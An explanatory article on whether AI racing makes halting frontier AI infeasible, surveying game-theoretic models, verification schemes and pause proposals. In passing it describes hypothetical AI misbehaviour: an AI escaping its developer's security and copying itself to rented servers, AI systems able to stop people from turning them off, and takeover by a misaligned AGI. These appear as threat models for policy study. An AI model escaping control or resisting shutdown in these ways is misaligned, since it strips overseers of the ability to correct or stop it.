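# Competitive lock-in: when racing makes it infeasible to stop frontier AI development

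## The claim and what it would take for it to be true

Competitive lock-in means that rivalry among AI companies, and among states, has left them no realistic way to collectively halt or slow frontier AI. Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time and the work of building more capable ones. The American companies OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI lead that work, and Chinese developers such as DeepSeek and Alibaba are some months behind.

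Demands to stop or slow frontier AI development go back at least to a 2023 open letter. In September 2026, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, called for slower development so that safety research and institutions could catch up. According to *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), a game-theoretic study of two competing AI firms, Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis and Elon Musk soon voiced support, and more than 1,300 computer scientists signed a letter asking the US government to back an international effort to develop the necessary tools. The obstacle, according to the study, is that a firm considering a slowdown has to account for competitors that might not slow down.

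The lock-in claim goes further than this familiar complaint about competition. In one of the strongest versions, *The Closing Window* (2026) argues that governments may lose the option to restrain AI development even if there is wide agreement by then that restraint is necessary. The paper describes trends that could remove the option entirely, rather than just make it harder to use, and describes many of them as irreversible.

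The claim is alarming because, if it is right, the last real chance to stop frontier AI development would come before AI had done anything bad enough to persuade most people to take it. People tend to accept expensive restrictions after something has gone wrong. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) sketches a fairly hopeful scenario of this kind, in which an AI system escapes its developer's security and copies itself to rented servers, the world manages to delete every copy, and governments take the scare as a sign of worse to come and agree to restrict new training runs. This scenario works only if it is still feasible to stop development after the scare, and under lock-in it would not be.

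The claim bundles four statements, any of which could turn out false while the others hold:

1. Rivalry is what removes the option to halt or slow frontier AI.
2. The removal lasts. A later change of mind, or of government, does not bring the option back.
3. It binds everyone together. Companies and states could not stop even by acting jointly.
4. It happens before AI does serious, visible harm.

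Most everyday evidence of racing supports only the claim that no company can stop alone, not the stronger claim that nobody can stop. A company that refuses to stop while its rivals carry on might still welcome a law that stopped them all. According to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026), in November 2026 Anthropic postponed the main training of its next flagship model by at least six weeks without waiting for anyone else, while Amodei wrote that only legislation would secure wide compliance. The delay was short, and smaller-scale research continued during it. But a firm that slows a little on its own and asks for a rule to slow everyone does not show that joint action is impossible.

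Rivalry may also be only part of what makes stopping infeasible. *The Closing Window* points to the spread of AI hardware, published research on training models across scattered machines, and the automation of AI research. Competition clearly drives the automation, but chips would keep spreading and researchers would keep publishing training methods even if the leading companies were not rivals. A treaty between rivals would not affect those two trends unless it specifically covered them.

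### How companies build frontier models

A model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters or weights, that turn an input such as a question into an output such as an answer. To find good values for the weights, a developer buys or rents tens of thousands of specialised chips and connects them in data centres. During pretraining, these chips process an enormous amount of text and other data, adjusting the weights a little at a time. Pretraining is the longest and most expensive stage, and it gives the model its basic abilities. Further training improves the model at following instructions, solving problems and using software.

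Researchers measure the size of a training run in FLOP, where one FLOP is a single arithmetic operation. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) treats this total as a key determinant of what a model can do, and proposes a "Compute Pause Button", a worldwide regime that would block dangerous development by controlling access to computing power. The proposal has some appeal because chips are physical objects that people can count.

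Ideas are harder to count than hardware. Algorithmic efficiency is how much capability a given amount of computing yields, and when it rises, a model of the same capability costs less to train. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, warns that if only computing power were limited, better algorithms would keep raising capabilities. It therefore restricts some research as well as hardware.

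A halt depends just as much on what happens after training. A developer that keeps the weights on its own servers and sells access can withdraw the model later. If it publishes the weights instead, anyone with the hardware can run and modify the open-weight model, and no government can recall every copy. Other developers can also cheaply reproduce part of a stronger model's ability through distillation, which means training a model on the stronger one's outputs.

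ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* treats distillation as one of several ways that followers benefit from the leader, which it collectively calls "drafting", after the cycling practice of riding in the leader's slipstream. Followers also reuse efficiency gains that the leaders have already proven, buy the same training material later at a lower price, read the leaders' blog posts, and sometimes steal secrets. ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese AI is about six to seven months behind the American frontier, and would be 13 to 14 months behind if it could not follow so closely. These are one analyst's estimates, but if they are even roughly right, a leader that stops also deprives its followers of some of what helps them advance, so it doesn't necessarily follow that they would overtake it.

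### Three meanings of "infeasible"

A halt is technically infeasible if nobody could enforce it. Scher and colleagues argue that enforcement has to be global, because a single project anywhere on earth to build artificial superintelligence (AI that far exceeds human performance at almost everything) would threaten everyone. They add that AI able to automate much of AI research could speed up the discovery of efficient algorithms, which could make up for restrictions on hardware. If training needed little enough hardware and could happen in enough places, inspectors could not stop it, however much political backing they had.

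Stopping frontier AI development is politically infeasible if governments could enforce a halt but no coalition would order one, and economically infeasible if the people who would bear the cost would refuse to bear it. Like many commentators, Chebaro conflates the two in *Man versus machine in the age of AI*, an opinion column of September 2026. He writes that Washington and Beijing have both made clear that they intend to press ahead, and that the industry has become too big to fail and "too big to slow down". A newspaper column is good evidence that people believe these claims, but rather poor evidence for the claims themselves.

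The three differ greatly in how long they last. An election or a disaster can remove a political obstacle within months, but no election can reverse the spread of cheap training. Economic obstacles fall somewhere in between, because they often work through politics. In *The date of AI Takeover*, the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo imagines a world in which fairly weak AI systems are already embedded in the economy and earn so much that opposition to slowing down becomes too strong to beat. Control is still technically possible in that world, but the people who want to slow down have left it too late to build a movement.

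Kokotajlo thinks the date to watch is when people trying to reduce the risk from AI can no longer reduce it much. This could happen years before any AI system holds power, and the loss might be gradual. Gabriel Alfour, an essayist on AI risk, distinguishes two points of no return. The hard one comes when AI systems can prevent people from turning them off. The soft one comes when people could still turn the systems off but will no longer want to, because the systems are too entangled with the economy, the armed forces, geopolitics or even people's love lives. Alfour thinks the soft point is quite likely to come first and is roughly as hard to recover from as the hard one, though critics object that political will comes and goes.

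The soft point is similar to competitive lock-in but not identical. Alfour's definition concerns turning off systems that people already depend on, whereas a halt would stop the development of more capable ones. The agreement that Scher and colleagues propose would leave current, safe applications in use. A country could therefore be unable to do without its existing AI and still forbid more capable systems. Dependence matters for lock-in mainly through the companies and investors whose plans assume that future models will arrive.

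### Halting, pausing and pacing

For this claim, a halt is a collective, enforced stop to building more capable frontier models, with no fixed end. A pause is a stop by one or more developers that they intend to be temporary. Pacing is deliberately slowing development without stopping it. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* puts all three on one scale, where each firm chooses a speed at every moment from zero (pausing) to one (racing at full speed).

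A restriction with "no fixed end" need not be permanent. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) points out that most proposals foresee an end to the limits, because a broad restriction gives up the benefits of better AI along with the dangers. The draft from Scher and colleagues sets no end date and would hold until development can go ahead without the risks they fear.

Axios' *First look* (2026) describes an essay advocating pacing, in which Kokotajlo and his co-authors ask the United States and China for a "verified slowdown" where several companies in several countries would scale up slowly and openly. Holding back a finished model for extra safety tests is different from pacing because, as ChinaTalk notes, a later release date does not by itself slow the growth of capability inside the laboratory.

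The lock-in claim is hard to establish because it requires showing that options milder than a full halt are also infeasible. If the major powers could no longer halt frontier AI development completely but could still agree to go at half speed, they would not be locked in.

### Two games people call a race

The usual argument for lock-in comes from game theory, the mathematics of decisions that depend on what others decide. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) describes, and then disputes, the critics' argument that a mutual moratorium is infeasible because each state would gain by defecting, even though all might be better off under it. The argument treats the race as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side prefers to race whatever the other does, although both would rather halt together than race together.

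In a stag hunt, each side prefers to halt if it is sure the other will, and prefers to race if it expects the other to race. The name comes from hunters who can catch a stag together but will hunt rabbits instead if they doubt their partners will cooperate.

Which of these games AI resembles depends heavily on how dangerous the prize is. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a post of August 2026 on the forum LessWrong, uses a simple set-up. If neither side builds superintelligence, nothing changes. If one side builds it, either that side wins and the other loses, or the system escapes control and both suffer catastrophe. If both build, each has an even chance of getting there first, and the risk of catastrophe is the same. Suppose, for illustration, that winning is worth 20, losing −20 and catastrophe −180. With a 5% chance of catastrophe the expected payoffs are as follows, A's first:

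| Prisoner's dilemma (5% risk) | B halts | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A halts** | 0, 0 | −28, 10 |
| **A races** | 10, −28 | −9, −9 |

If B halts, A gets 10 by racing and nothing by halting. If B races, A gets −9 by racing and −28 by halting. So A races either way, B reasons likewise, and they end at −9 each when they could have had zero. Now raise the chance of catastrophe to 20% and leave everything else alone:

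| Stag hunt (20% risk) | B halts | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A halts** | 0, 0 | −52, −20 |
| **A races** | −20, −52 | −36, −36 |

A now loses 20 by racing if the other side has halted, but racing is still better for A than halting if the other side races (−36 versus −52). "Everyone halts" and "everyone races" are both stable, because neither side gains by switching alone.

With these values, the switch comes at a 10% risk, where the expected gain from winning equals the expected loss from catastrophe. If catastrophe were 99 times as bad as winning is good, the switch would come at a 1% risk, by the post's calculation. How much a side dreads losing does not affect this threshold.

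The size of the risk affects how much trust a halt requires. In the second table, A does better by halting if it puts the chance that B will halt above about 44%. At a risk of 11%, barely past the switch, A would need to be about 90% sure. *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI* (Wagman, 2026) similarly argues that restraint is rational only if each side is confident enough that the other is constrained too. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) calls this structure a trust dilemma and proposes verification as the remedy, meaning the ways in which parties check that others keep an agreement. Verification raises confidence without changing the payoffs. Because the confidence required is always less than certainty, imperfect checks may be enough.

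*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) also models two countries, each choosing between a baseline and an accelerated path. The game is a prisoner's dilemma when the extra expected gain from accelerating alone exceeds the shared loss from a riskier system, and much like a stag hunt when the loss is larger. One country or the other always builds the technology in this model, so it bears more on pacing than on a halt. The model also assumes that both countries have the same view of the danger, which is optimistic. In the LessWrong set-up, a government that put the risk at 2% would race even against one that put it at 20%.

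Neither a prisoner's dilemma nor a stag hunt is enough to establish lock-in. In a prisoner's dilemma, an enforced rule would leave everyone better off, and companies within one country have a government that could impose one. In a stag hunt, the players can already choose to stop, but they lack assurance that the others will too. Establishing lock-in therefore requires empirical evidence that nobody can change the payoffs or provide that assurance.

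### Evidence for each part

Formal models can help test whether rivalry is the cause by identifying the beliefs under which racing persists. Finding out whether anyone holds those beliefs requires looking at what governments have written and what companies have done since 2023. Evidence on whether rivals could stop together comes from engineering studies of enforcement and from the history of arms control, where distrustful rivals sometimes did so. Whether the loss of the ability to stop would last depends partly on measured trends in cost and capability, which seldom reverse, and partly on investment and public opinion, which can reverse.

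Timing is the hardest part of the claim to test, because the ability to stop would be lost before any event revealed the loss. Past responses to accidents and simulated crises provide partial evidence, as do proposed warning signs, although *The Closing Window* concedes that nobody knows how much spread of hardware would be too much. Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow* reports that Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate and pioneer of the field, gave the US Congress "maybe a year" to act. It also reports that in November 2026 Meta's head of AI, Alexandr Wang, warned of an approaching point beyond which people could lose control. Wang also urged his industry to stop assuming that superintelligence is inevitable, which suggests he thought it could still be avoided.

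## Models of why rivals keep racing

In the two-by-two games above, each side can only halt or race. Developers also choose how careful to be, and care takes time that a rival can use to get ahead. Several formal models of this choice provide good support for the first part of the lock-in claim, that rivalry alone can push sensible people into a reckless race. But the best-known models leave out the option to stop, so they provide little evidence about whether anyone still has it.

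### Safety against speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, c, drawn uniformly at random between 0 and an upper limit, μ. Each team then chooses a level of safety, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (total safety). Safety slows a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first. The danger depends only on the winner's level of safety, since its AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

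A team gets 1 if its own AI works, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival's AI works, where e stands for enmity. At e = 0 a team does not care who wins, and at e = 1 it regards a rival's success as being as bad as a disaster.

Take two teams with e = 1 and μ = 1, and suppose that neither knows its own capability or its rival's. Both start at a safety of 0.8. If one team cuts its safety by 0.01, its chance of winning rises by one percentage point. Winning is worth 0.8 to it (the chance that its AI works), so it gains 0.008. The cut also adds one percentage point to the risk of disaster in the half of cases where the team would have won anyway, a loss of 0.005. The gain is larger than the loss, so both teams cut their safety. With each cut the gain shrinks, because winning is worth less when the AI is less safe. At a safety of 0.5, the gain and the loss are both 0.005, so the teams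 stop cutting.

The teams have now reached a Nash equilibrium, meaning that neither can gain by changing its choice alone. The chance of disaster is 50%, and each team's expected payoff is 0.25. If both had stuck to total safety, each team's expected payoff would have been 0.5.

With n teams, the equilibrium safety in this case is μ/(en), up to a maximum of 1. Armstrong and his co-authors also solve two cases where the teams know more. If each team knows only its own capability, x, it chooses a safety of x/(en − e + 1), so weak teams gamble and strong ones can afford precautions. If everyone knows everyone's capability, the leader's safety is its lead over the runner-up divided by e, so a close pursuer makes for a careless leader. With μ = 1, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

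| | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows all |
|---|---|---|---|
| **2 teams, e = 1** | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| **2 teams, e = 0.5** | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| **5 teams, e = 1** | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| **5 teams, e = 0.5** | 60% | 72% | 67% |

In this model, more teams and more enmity both generally raise the risk, and the risk is lowest when teams know nothing about anyone's capability. But adding teams can also lower the risk. When capability varies so widely that skimping on safety gains little (for example, μ = 6 and e = 0.5), and each team knows only its own capability, going from two teams to five cuts the risk from about 2% to about 0.5%. This is because only weak teams skimp on safety in that case, and a weak team is unlikely to beat four others.

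These results assume that every team builds an AI and that none can decline to take part. Even a team that chooses total safety is still building one. The model therefore describes how recklessly teams would race, but not whether they could stop. Armstrong and colleagues don't treat the outcome as a trap, and suggest that teams could move away from the equilibrium by building trust, merging projects and making agreements. In the first example above, an agreement to be fully safe, which would amount to pacing, would double each team's expected payoff.

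### Luck and secrecy

In that model the team with the highest score always wins. Real research also involves luck, which *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) adds through a quantity called decisiveness. When decisiveness is low, a small lead hardly matters. A state with a lead of 0.1 wins about 52% of the time when decisiveness is 1 and about 99% when it is 50.

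Decisive races are usually more dangerous, because competitors are tempted to cut corners only if doing so makes them much more likely to win. Emery-Xu et al. give the atomic bomb as an example. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium-235 needed for a bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and American, German and Soviet scientists were still publishing important results on fission. By 1942 the estimates had narrowed enough for the United States to forecast when it would have a bomb. It then spent heavily on the project and, according to the paper, gave safety less weight.

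Knowing a rival's capability can make a race safer or more dangerous. If the states learn that they are far apart, the laggard has little reason to gamble and the leader has room to be careful, but if they learn that they are close, both take more risks with safety. In one simulation, when enmity is strong, openness is safer than secrecy if decisiveness is below about 6 and more dangerous if it is above that.

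Emery-Xu and colleagues offer a Cold War example of each danger. In 1957 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that factories were turning out missiles "like sausages", and the US Air Force privately believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead. The United States responded with a rapid missile build-up, which honest disclosure might have prevented. By 1961 it had 40 intercontinental missiles to the Soviet Union's four, and by 1965 it had more than 1,000. The Soviet satellite Sputnik, by contrast, showed everyone that the Soviet Union really was slightly ahead in space, and the Americans rushed to launch their own satellite within four months. This history provides one case of secrecy when the rivals were far apart and one of openness when they were close, so it illustrates the mechanism but is weak evidence of how often it operates.

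This may be a problem for verification, since inspectors make rivals better informed, but it applies more to a pacing agreement between two close competitors than to a full halt. The information in these models is about how capable a rival is while it keeps racing, whereas inspectors policing a halt would mainly report whether the rival is building at all. They would usually learn something about its capabilities too, so a halt doesn't remove the problem entirely.

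Emery-Xu et al. also drop the assumption that only the winner can cause a disaster. If the loser's carelessness matters too, each state benefits less from its own precautions and takes fewer. When enmity is at its maximum and nobody knows anyone's capability, splitting responsibility equally can halve the level of safety. Shared responsibility seems closer to the actual AI industry, where several companies run powerful models at once.

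Here too, every state is already in the race, and the model takes each state's budget as given. The paper acknowledges that if states could choose how much to spend, the best choice might be to stay out, and it notes that most countries have never invested in a nuclear weapons programme.

### Why a player would invest in its own ruin

Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, reaches a bleaker result. Two players decide when to deploy artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do essentially all human cognitive work, in a preemption game, where each tries to move before the other. The first to deploy wins the whole prize, worth V. Deploying costs I. The AI is safe with probability π; otherwise both players are ruined and each loses D.

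Suppose, for illustration, that the prize is worth 100, deploying costs 10, the chance of safety is 80%, and ruin is a loss of 1,000.

1. A player that deploys first expects 80 from the prize, loses 200 to the risk of ruin and pays 10, for a total of −130.
2. A player that waits while its rival deploys gets no prize and pays nothing, but it faces the same 20% chance of ruin, for a total of −200.
3. Since −130 is better than −200, each player tries to deploy first, although it expects to end up far worse off than if AGI had never existed.

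If the cost of ruin doubles to 2,000, deploying first gives −330 and waiting gives −400, so the difference is still 70. Ruin harms both players equally whoever causes it, so it drops out of the comparison, which Tan calls the cancellation effect. With a ruin cost of 1,000, a player prefers leading to following whenever the prize is worth more than 12.5, but deploying is worthwhile in its own right only above 262.5. The range between those values is the "suicide region". A higher ruin cost raises the upper limit but doesn't change the lower one, so in the basic model it makes more of the racing self-destructive without making anyone race sooner.

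Danger speeds up the race if a player believes that its own AI would be safer than its rival's. Suppose it puts the chance that its own AI would be safe at 85% and the rival's at 75%. Going first then cuts the risk of ruin by ten percentage points. If ruin means a loss of 100, that reduction is worth 10 to the player, even if the prize is worthless. Tan finds this reasoning in public statements by Amodei, Musk and Altman. If each of them believes that his own company is the safest, at least two are wrong.

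The whole result depends on step 2, which assumes that your rival will deploy even if you wait. Tan is open about this, and describes a race already under way where the opponent's acceleration is "the default rather than a strategic choice to be deterred". In the model by Abraham and colleagues, by contrast, the countries are still choosing whether to accelerate, which is why greater danger can favour cooperation.

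Adding the missing outcome, in which neither player deploys, and valuing it at zero turns the game into a stag hunt. A player that expects its rival to hold off compares 0 with −130 and holds off too, but a player that expects its rival to deploy still does better by trying to deploy first. This result doesn't depend on the particular numbers chosen, because the suicide region is defined as the range where leading beats following but has a negative expected value. Everywhere in that range, if doing without AGI is worth zero, both players would prefer that nobody deployed, and neither would want to break a halt that it trusted the other to keep.

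A bigger prize turns the game into a prisoner's dilemma. If V rises to 400, deploying alone brings a player +110, so it would be tempted to break a halt even if it fully trusted the other side. If both race with even odds, each expects −45. Growing confidence in the rewards of AGI therefore looks like a bigger obstacle to a halt than growing fear of AGI.

Tan expects little from voluntary pause agreements because they leave the payoffs unchanged, and proposes two ways to change them. The first is to make developers post collateral that they forfeit if they deploy without a safety certificate. To close the incentive gap fully, the collateral would have to be twice the loss from ruin, and Tan concedes that nobody could post that much. The second is to share the prize. In Tan's example, the follower would need about 49% of it to bring deployment into line with both players' interests. These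 remedies matter a lot if the race is a prisoner's dilemma and much less if it is a stag hunt. Tan accepts that reliable monitoring could calm the race while the rival is far from being able to deploy, but the temptation to sprint returns as the rival gets close.

### Nuclear restraint and the missing second strike

Katja Grace, an AI risk researcher, argues in *Let's think about slowing down AI* that the payoffs of the AI race may not form a prisoner's dilemma. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, the LessWrong post that the two payoff tables come from, credits her with making the point several times over the years.

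The post is partly a response to Hunter Ash, a commentator who thinks comparisons with nuclear restraint fail. Nuclear powers refrain from striking first because the victim could still retaliate. With AGI, in Ash's view, the winner takes everything, the loser cannot retaliate by building its own afterwards, and "there is no pause button". Tan formalizes this argument. In a nuclear standoff, a country that waits survives, so the harm from war falls only on a country that attacks and doesn't cancel out when the two choices are compared. With the numbers above, a prize would have to be worth 262.5 to justify a nuclear first strike, compared with 12.5 to justify deploying AGI.

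In the stag hunt version of the AI race, a builder holds back because its own machine might kill it, not because it fears retaliation. Ash is right that a decisive first strike would remove the fear of retaliation, but the builder would still have this reason to hold back. The LessWrong post compares the danger to the wartime worry that an atomic explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Physicists calculated that this was very unlikely. If they had found it likely, each side would have had its own reason not to build the bomb, as long as it could be sure that the other wouldn't build one either.

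A decisive first strike does change how much trust a halt needs. If losing is five times as bad as in the earlier stag hunt table, at −100 instead of −20, the game is still a stag hunt, but each side must be about 71% confident that the other will halt, up from about 44%. This is a serious obstacle, but Ash's point about retaliation can't establish anything stronger by itself.

Ash does win the argument if the people deciding think catastrophe is unlikely enough or value victory highly enough. For example, if winning is as good as catastrophe is bad, the risk has to be above 50% before a halt can sustain itself. One commenter on the post notes that fast progress could let people live more or less forever instead of dying of old age, which might make victory very attractive to a powerful individual. But according to the post, Amodei and Musk have both put the risk of catastrophe at 10% or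 more. If they think catastrophe is more than nine times as bad as winning is good, these estimates put them in a stag hunt. Governments may not share their estimates.

### Arguing from the racers' own premises

Katzke and Futerman grant the two main premises of the case for the United States racing to build superintelligence, without trying to settle how likely catastrophe is. The first premise is that whoever builds superintelligence will gain a decisive military advantage. This would require the jump in capability to be sudden, since others could match or interrupt a gradual one, and to defeat an enemy's nuclear deterrent. The second premise is that states are rational, well informed and concerned above all with their own survival.

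If both premises hold, a rival has good reason to see the project as a threat to its existence, and might attack data centres or chip factories before the project is finished. Katzke and Futerman see three ways for the racing state to avoid this. The rival might not understand what is at stake, which contradicts the second premise. The project might stay secret, which is hard at the necessary scale. Or the rival might expect to win the race itself, in which case the racing state can hardly count on winning. So the AI race may involve retaliation, which could come early, while the loser is still able to retaliate.

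A state that escaped attack would still have to control the AI it built, and an AI able to overpower a superpower's armed forces could also destroy the state that made it. Control would be hardest if the AI's capabilities jumped suddenly, which is what a decisive advantage requires. Even if a superintelligence were obedient, whoever directed it would gain enormous domestic power, perhaps enough to end the liberal democracy that the race was supposed to protect.

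This is a good argument against someone who holds both premises and thinks that racing is safe, but it works less well as a prediction. A government that trusts its engineers and expects its rivals not to attack could accept both premises and race anyway. Katzke and Futerman's conclusion that the race is a trust dilemma depends on states judging the dangers to be large enough. They also say that a superintelligence project would be easy to distinguish from civilian AI and separate from the wider economy, and therefore easier to verify. That description fits a secret government laboratory better than it fits companies that sell their most advanced models to the public.

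*Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) argues that the case for racing needs four assumptions: AGI is feasible soon, controlling it allows one actor to dominate the rest, a nation's security depends on who that actor is, and somebody else is racing or will race. Even if all four hold, the paper argues, racing brings too many separate dangers, including takeover by a misaligned AGI, misuse by whoever controls it, preventive war, and a slow transfer of power to AI systems that each behave as intended. Doubting one of these dangers gives little reason to doubt the others. The paper then questions whether AGI would let one actor dominate and whether the rival will race.

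That last point directly conflicts with Tan's model. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum accept that racing may be justified against an opponent who is certain to race, but they deny that any opponent is certain to. They think a country that races gives its rival a reason to race too, and that offering to cooperate may give the rival a reason not to. If they are right, Tan's model treats the opponent's conduct as fixed when it is partly a result of the behaviour the model is meant to explain.

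They also report a counterargument that deserves more attention than it gets in the formal models. Researchers may need very capable AI systems to learn how to make such systems safe, both as objects of study and as research assistants. If so, slowing the frontier also slows safety work, and delay helps less than it seems to. In Tan's model, time spent on safety research always raises the chance of a good outcome. Someone who doubts that will see less benefit in halting, whatever rivals do.

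### What a stable race leaves open

Given their assumptions, the models show that a race can be a stable equilibrium among rational players who all dislike it. This supports the lock-in claim, because it means the race can go on without anyone being foolish or wicked. But the 50% disaster in the first example is also stable, and the two teams could still escape it with a binding agreement. To show that cooperation is unavailable, a model would have to let the players try to cooperate and show that they fail. Armstrong et al. and Tan instead solve for what each player does separately.

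Models that allow for restraint or cooperation have more mixed results. Root's *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (2026) finds that adding risks that build up over time, such as misuse and loss of control, could create conditions for cooperation. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, which models when states deploy technologies before learning to make them safe, finds that a lagging state sometimes holds back even without an agreement. If the rivals are only moderately hostile, or the lagging state is not very capable, it does not deploy the risky technology unless it catches up with the leader.

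*The IAEA Solution* models a bargain in which the laggard gives up one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. The bargain can sometimes enforce itself, because each side does better by keeping it than by breaking it. But when the rewards of coming first are high, it prevents a race only if the gap between leader and laggard falls within certain ranges. On this analysis, rivals could lose the chance of a deal because one of them pulled ahead or caught up, even if each wanted a deal as much as before.

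## A model of how long a mutual pause could hold

*Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), by Texas A&M economist Li Gan, describes how rivals could also lose the chance of a deal while the gap between them stays the same. Suppose two countries stop improving their AI but keep building data centres. The longer the pause lasts, the faster either could progress if it secretly resumed, and the less time the other would have to notice and respond. In Gan's main example, the countries can sustain a pause for 18.9 months before the monitoring it needs costs more than the pause is worth to them.

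The 18.9-month figure is an estimate of how long an agreement could last once it has begun, not a deadline for reaching one. It depends heavily on numbers that Gan chose for illustration.

### Plan A

Gan presents the model as a test for Plan A, a proposal from the AI Futures Project, the research group Kokotajlo heads. The group published it in July 2026 as a detailed scenario, *AI 2040*, and describes it as a recommendation, not a prediction. In the scenario, superintelligence would have arrived in 2030, but the American and Chinese governments act to delay it until 2040.

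In Gan's account, the two countries agree in 2029 to avoid a race, pause frontier development in 2035 at the level of top human experts, and restart in 2040. During the pause, each side declares its computing power, inspectors count chips and audit data centres, and developers train models only in audited facilities.

80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, an interview with Kokotajlo, describes some of the plan's principles. Frontier training centres would publish their research, including training methods. Companies in several countries would reach similar levels of capability, so that no project gained an overwhelming lead. If the deal broke down, each side could destroy the computing power the other had added since signing. To allow this without starting a world war, the United States would build its new data centres in Mongolia, and China would build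 its new ones in Canada.

Friedman reports in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that the plan's authors individually give it a 3–15% chance of happening. They also estimate about a 48% chance that the agreement would collapse or become seriously impaired within ten years.

### Why a halted leader stays ahead longer than its lead

In Gan's main example, the leader is six months ahead, and in the model the follower takes twelve months to catch up after the leader stops. It takes longer than six months because the follower relies partly on its own research and partly on absorbing the leader's advances, which Gan calls diffusion. Once the leader has stopped, there is less and less left to absorb.

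Let G be the gap in capability, *a* the speed of the follower's own research, and δ the share of the gap that diffusion closes each month. The catch-up time, T*, is how long the follower needs to reach the level at which the leader stopped. Gan derives it as follows:

1. The follower moves at a speed of a + δG, so after the leader halts, the gap changes at a rate of −a − δG.
2. If the gap is G₀ at the start, then after t months it is (G₀ + a/δ)e^(−δt) − a/δ.
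3. The follower catches up when this reaches zero, which happens when e^(δt) = 1 + δG₀/a.
4. Let u stand for δG₀/a, the ratio of diffusion to own research at the moment of the halt. Then T* = ln(1 + u)/δ.

If the initial gap is 100 points, a six-month lead and a twelve-month catch-up time imply that the follower starts by gaining about 3.4 points a month from its own research and 13.3 from diffusion. At that combined rate of 16.7 points a month, it would close the gap in six months. But diffusion adds only 6.6 points a month by the time the gap has halved, and at the very end the follower gains only the 3.4 points from its own research.

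The twelve months is an assumption that Gan takes from the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* (August 2026), which estimates that the American lead over China is about four to eight months and that China would need approximately a year to catch up if the United States halted. Gan works backwards from these estimates to find how much of the follower's initial progress would have to come from diffusion. The share is 81% in the full model, where research speeds up as AI improves. With the simpler formula above, it is 94% for a four-month lead and 58% for an eight-month lead. Nobody has measured this share directly. The derivation explains how a short lead and a long catch-up time could both be true, but it isn't evidence for either estimate.

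The same reasoning applies to a leader that slows down without stopping. The follower never overtakes a leader that improves at least as fast as the follower does through its own research. In Gan's calibration, the leader can do this by devoting only about 0.9% of its computing power to improving capability, compared with 50% at full speed. At that pace, though, the lead shrinks to almost nothing.

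A mutual pause avoids this problem because both sides stop. In Gan's simulations, the chance of catastrophe is 80% if both countries race, 29% if the leader alone pauses for 12 months and does safety research, and 7% if both pause for 24 months. These figures assume that the first country to build AI better than human scientists in every field also ends the danger from the other country's programme. Without that assumption, the chance of catastrophe with a 24-month mutual pause rises to 79%, because the follower finishes its own less careful programme after the pause.

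### The price of deterring a breakout

A pause gives each country a reason to attempt a breakout, a secret advance while the other complies. Gan's game gives both countries the same payoffs:

| Outcome for one country | Payoff |
|---|---|
| It breaks out and the other does not respond | 3.2 |
| Both keep the pause | 2.5 |
| Both race | 1.0 |
| It keeps the pause while the other breaks out | 0.6 |

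A country's payoff is the value of what it stands to keep, multiplied by the chance of avoiding catastrophe, minus 0.8 for developing AI or 0.2 for pausing. Survival is worth 1, and sole control of the technology is worth another 4. The chance of catastrophe is 10% if both countries pause, 20% if one advances and 40% if both do. A successful breakout, in which only one country advances, is therefore worth 80% of 5, minus 0.8, which is 3.2.

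This is a prisoner's dilemma, so without monitoring each country would race. Monitoring helps if it detects a breakout within the response window, the time the complying country has to act before the breakout becomes decisive. The complying country then restarts its own programme, and both countries race. The threat to restart is credible because racing is worth 1.0 to that country and waiting is worth only 0.6.

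Suppose inspectors uncover a breakout at an average rate of m findings a month, and the response window is w months. A side that cheats goes undetected through the window with probability e^(−mw) and gets 3.2. If it is caught, it gets 1.0. Keeping the pause gives it 2.5, so cheating is no better than complying if mw is at least ln(2.2/1.5), or 0.383. The response window for a breakout by the follower is its catch-up time, which is 12 months at the start, so deterrence then requires 0.383/12, or about 0.032 findings a month.

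The countries also have to be willing to accept the monitoring. Each gains 1.5 from a pause compared with a race, and in the example monitoring lowers each country's payoff by 27 times m. They will therefore accept an m of at most 1.5/27, or about 0.056 findings a month. At that level, they can deter a breakout if the response window is at least 0.383/0.056, which is 6.89 months using unrounded figures.

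The response window shrinks because computing power doubles every six months in the model, whether or not anyone is improving AI. Gan assumes that quadrupling the computing power used for research doubles its pace, so a secret programme's research capacity doubles every year. The follower starts from the same place and has the same distance to cover, but it covers it faster:

| Months into the pause | Follower's catch-up time (months) | Findings needed per month |
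|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.00 | 0.032 |
| 6 | 10.25 | 0.037 |
| 12 | 8.61 | 0.045 |
| 18 | 7.10 | 0.054 |
| 24 | 5.74 | 0.067 |

The catch-up time falls below 6.89 months at month 18.9. Inspectors could still deter a breakout after that, but both countries would rather race than pay for the inspections.

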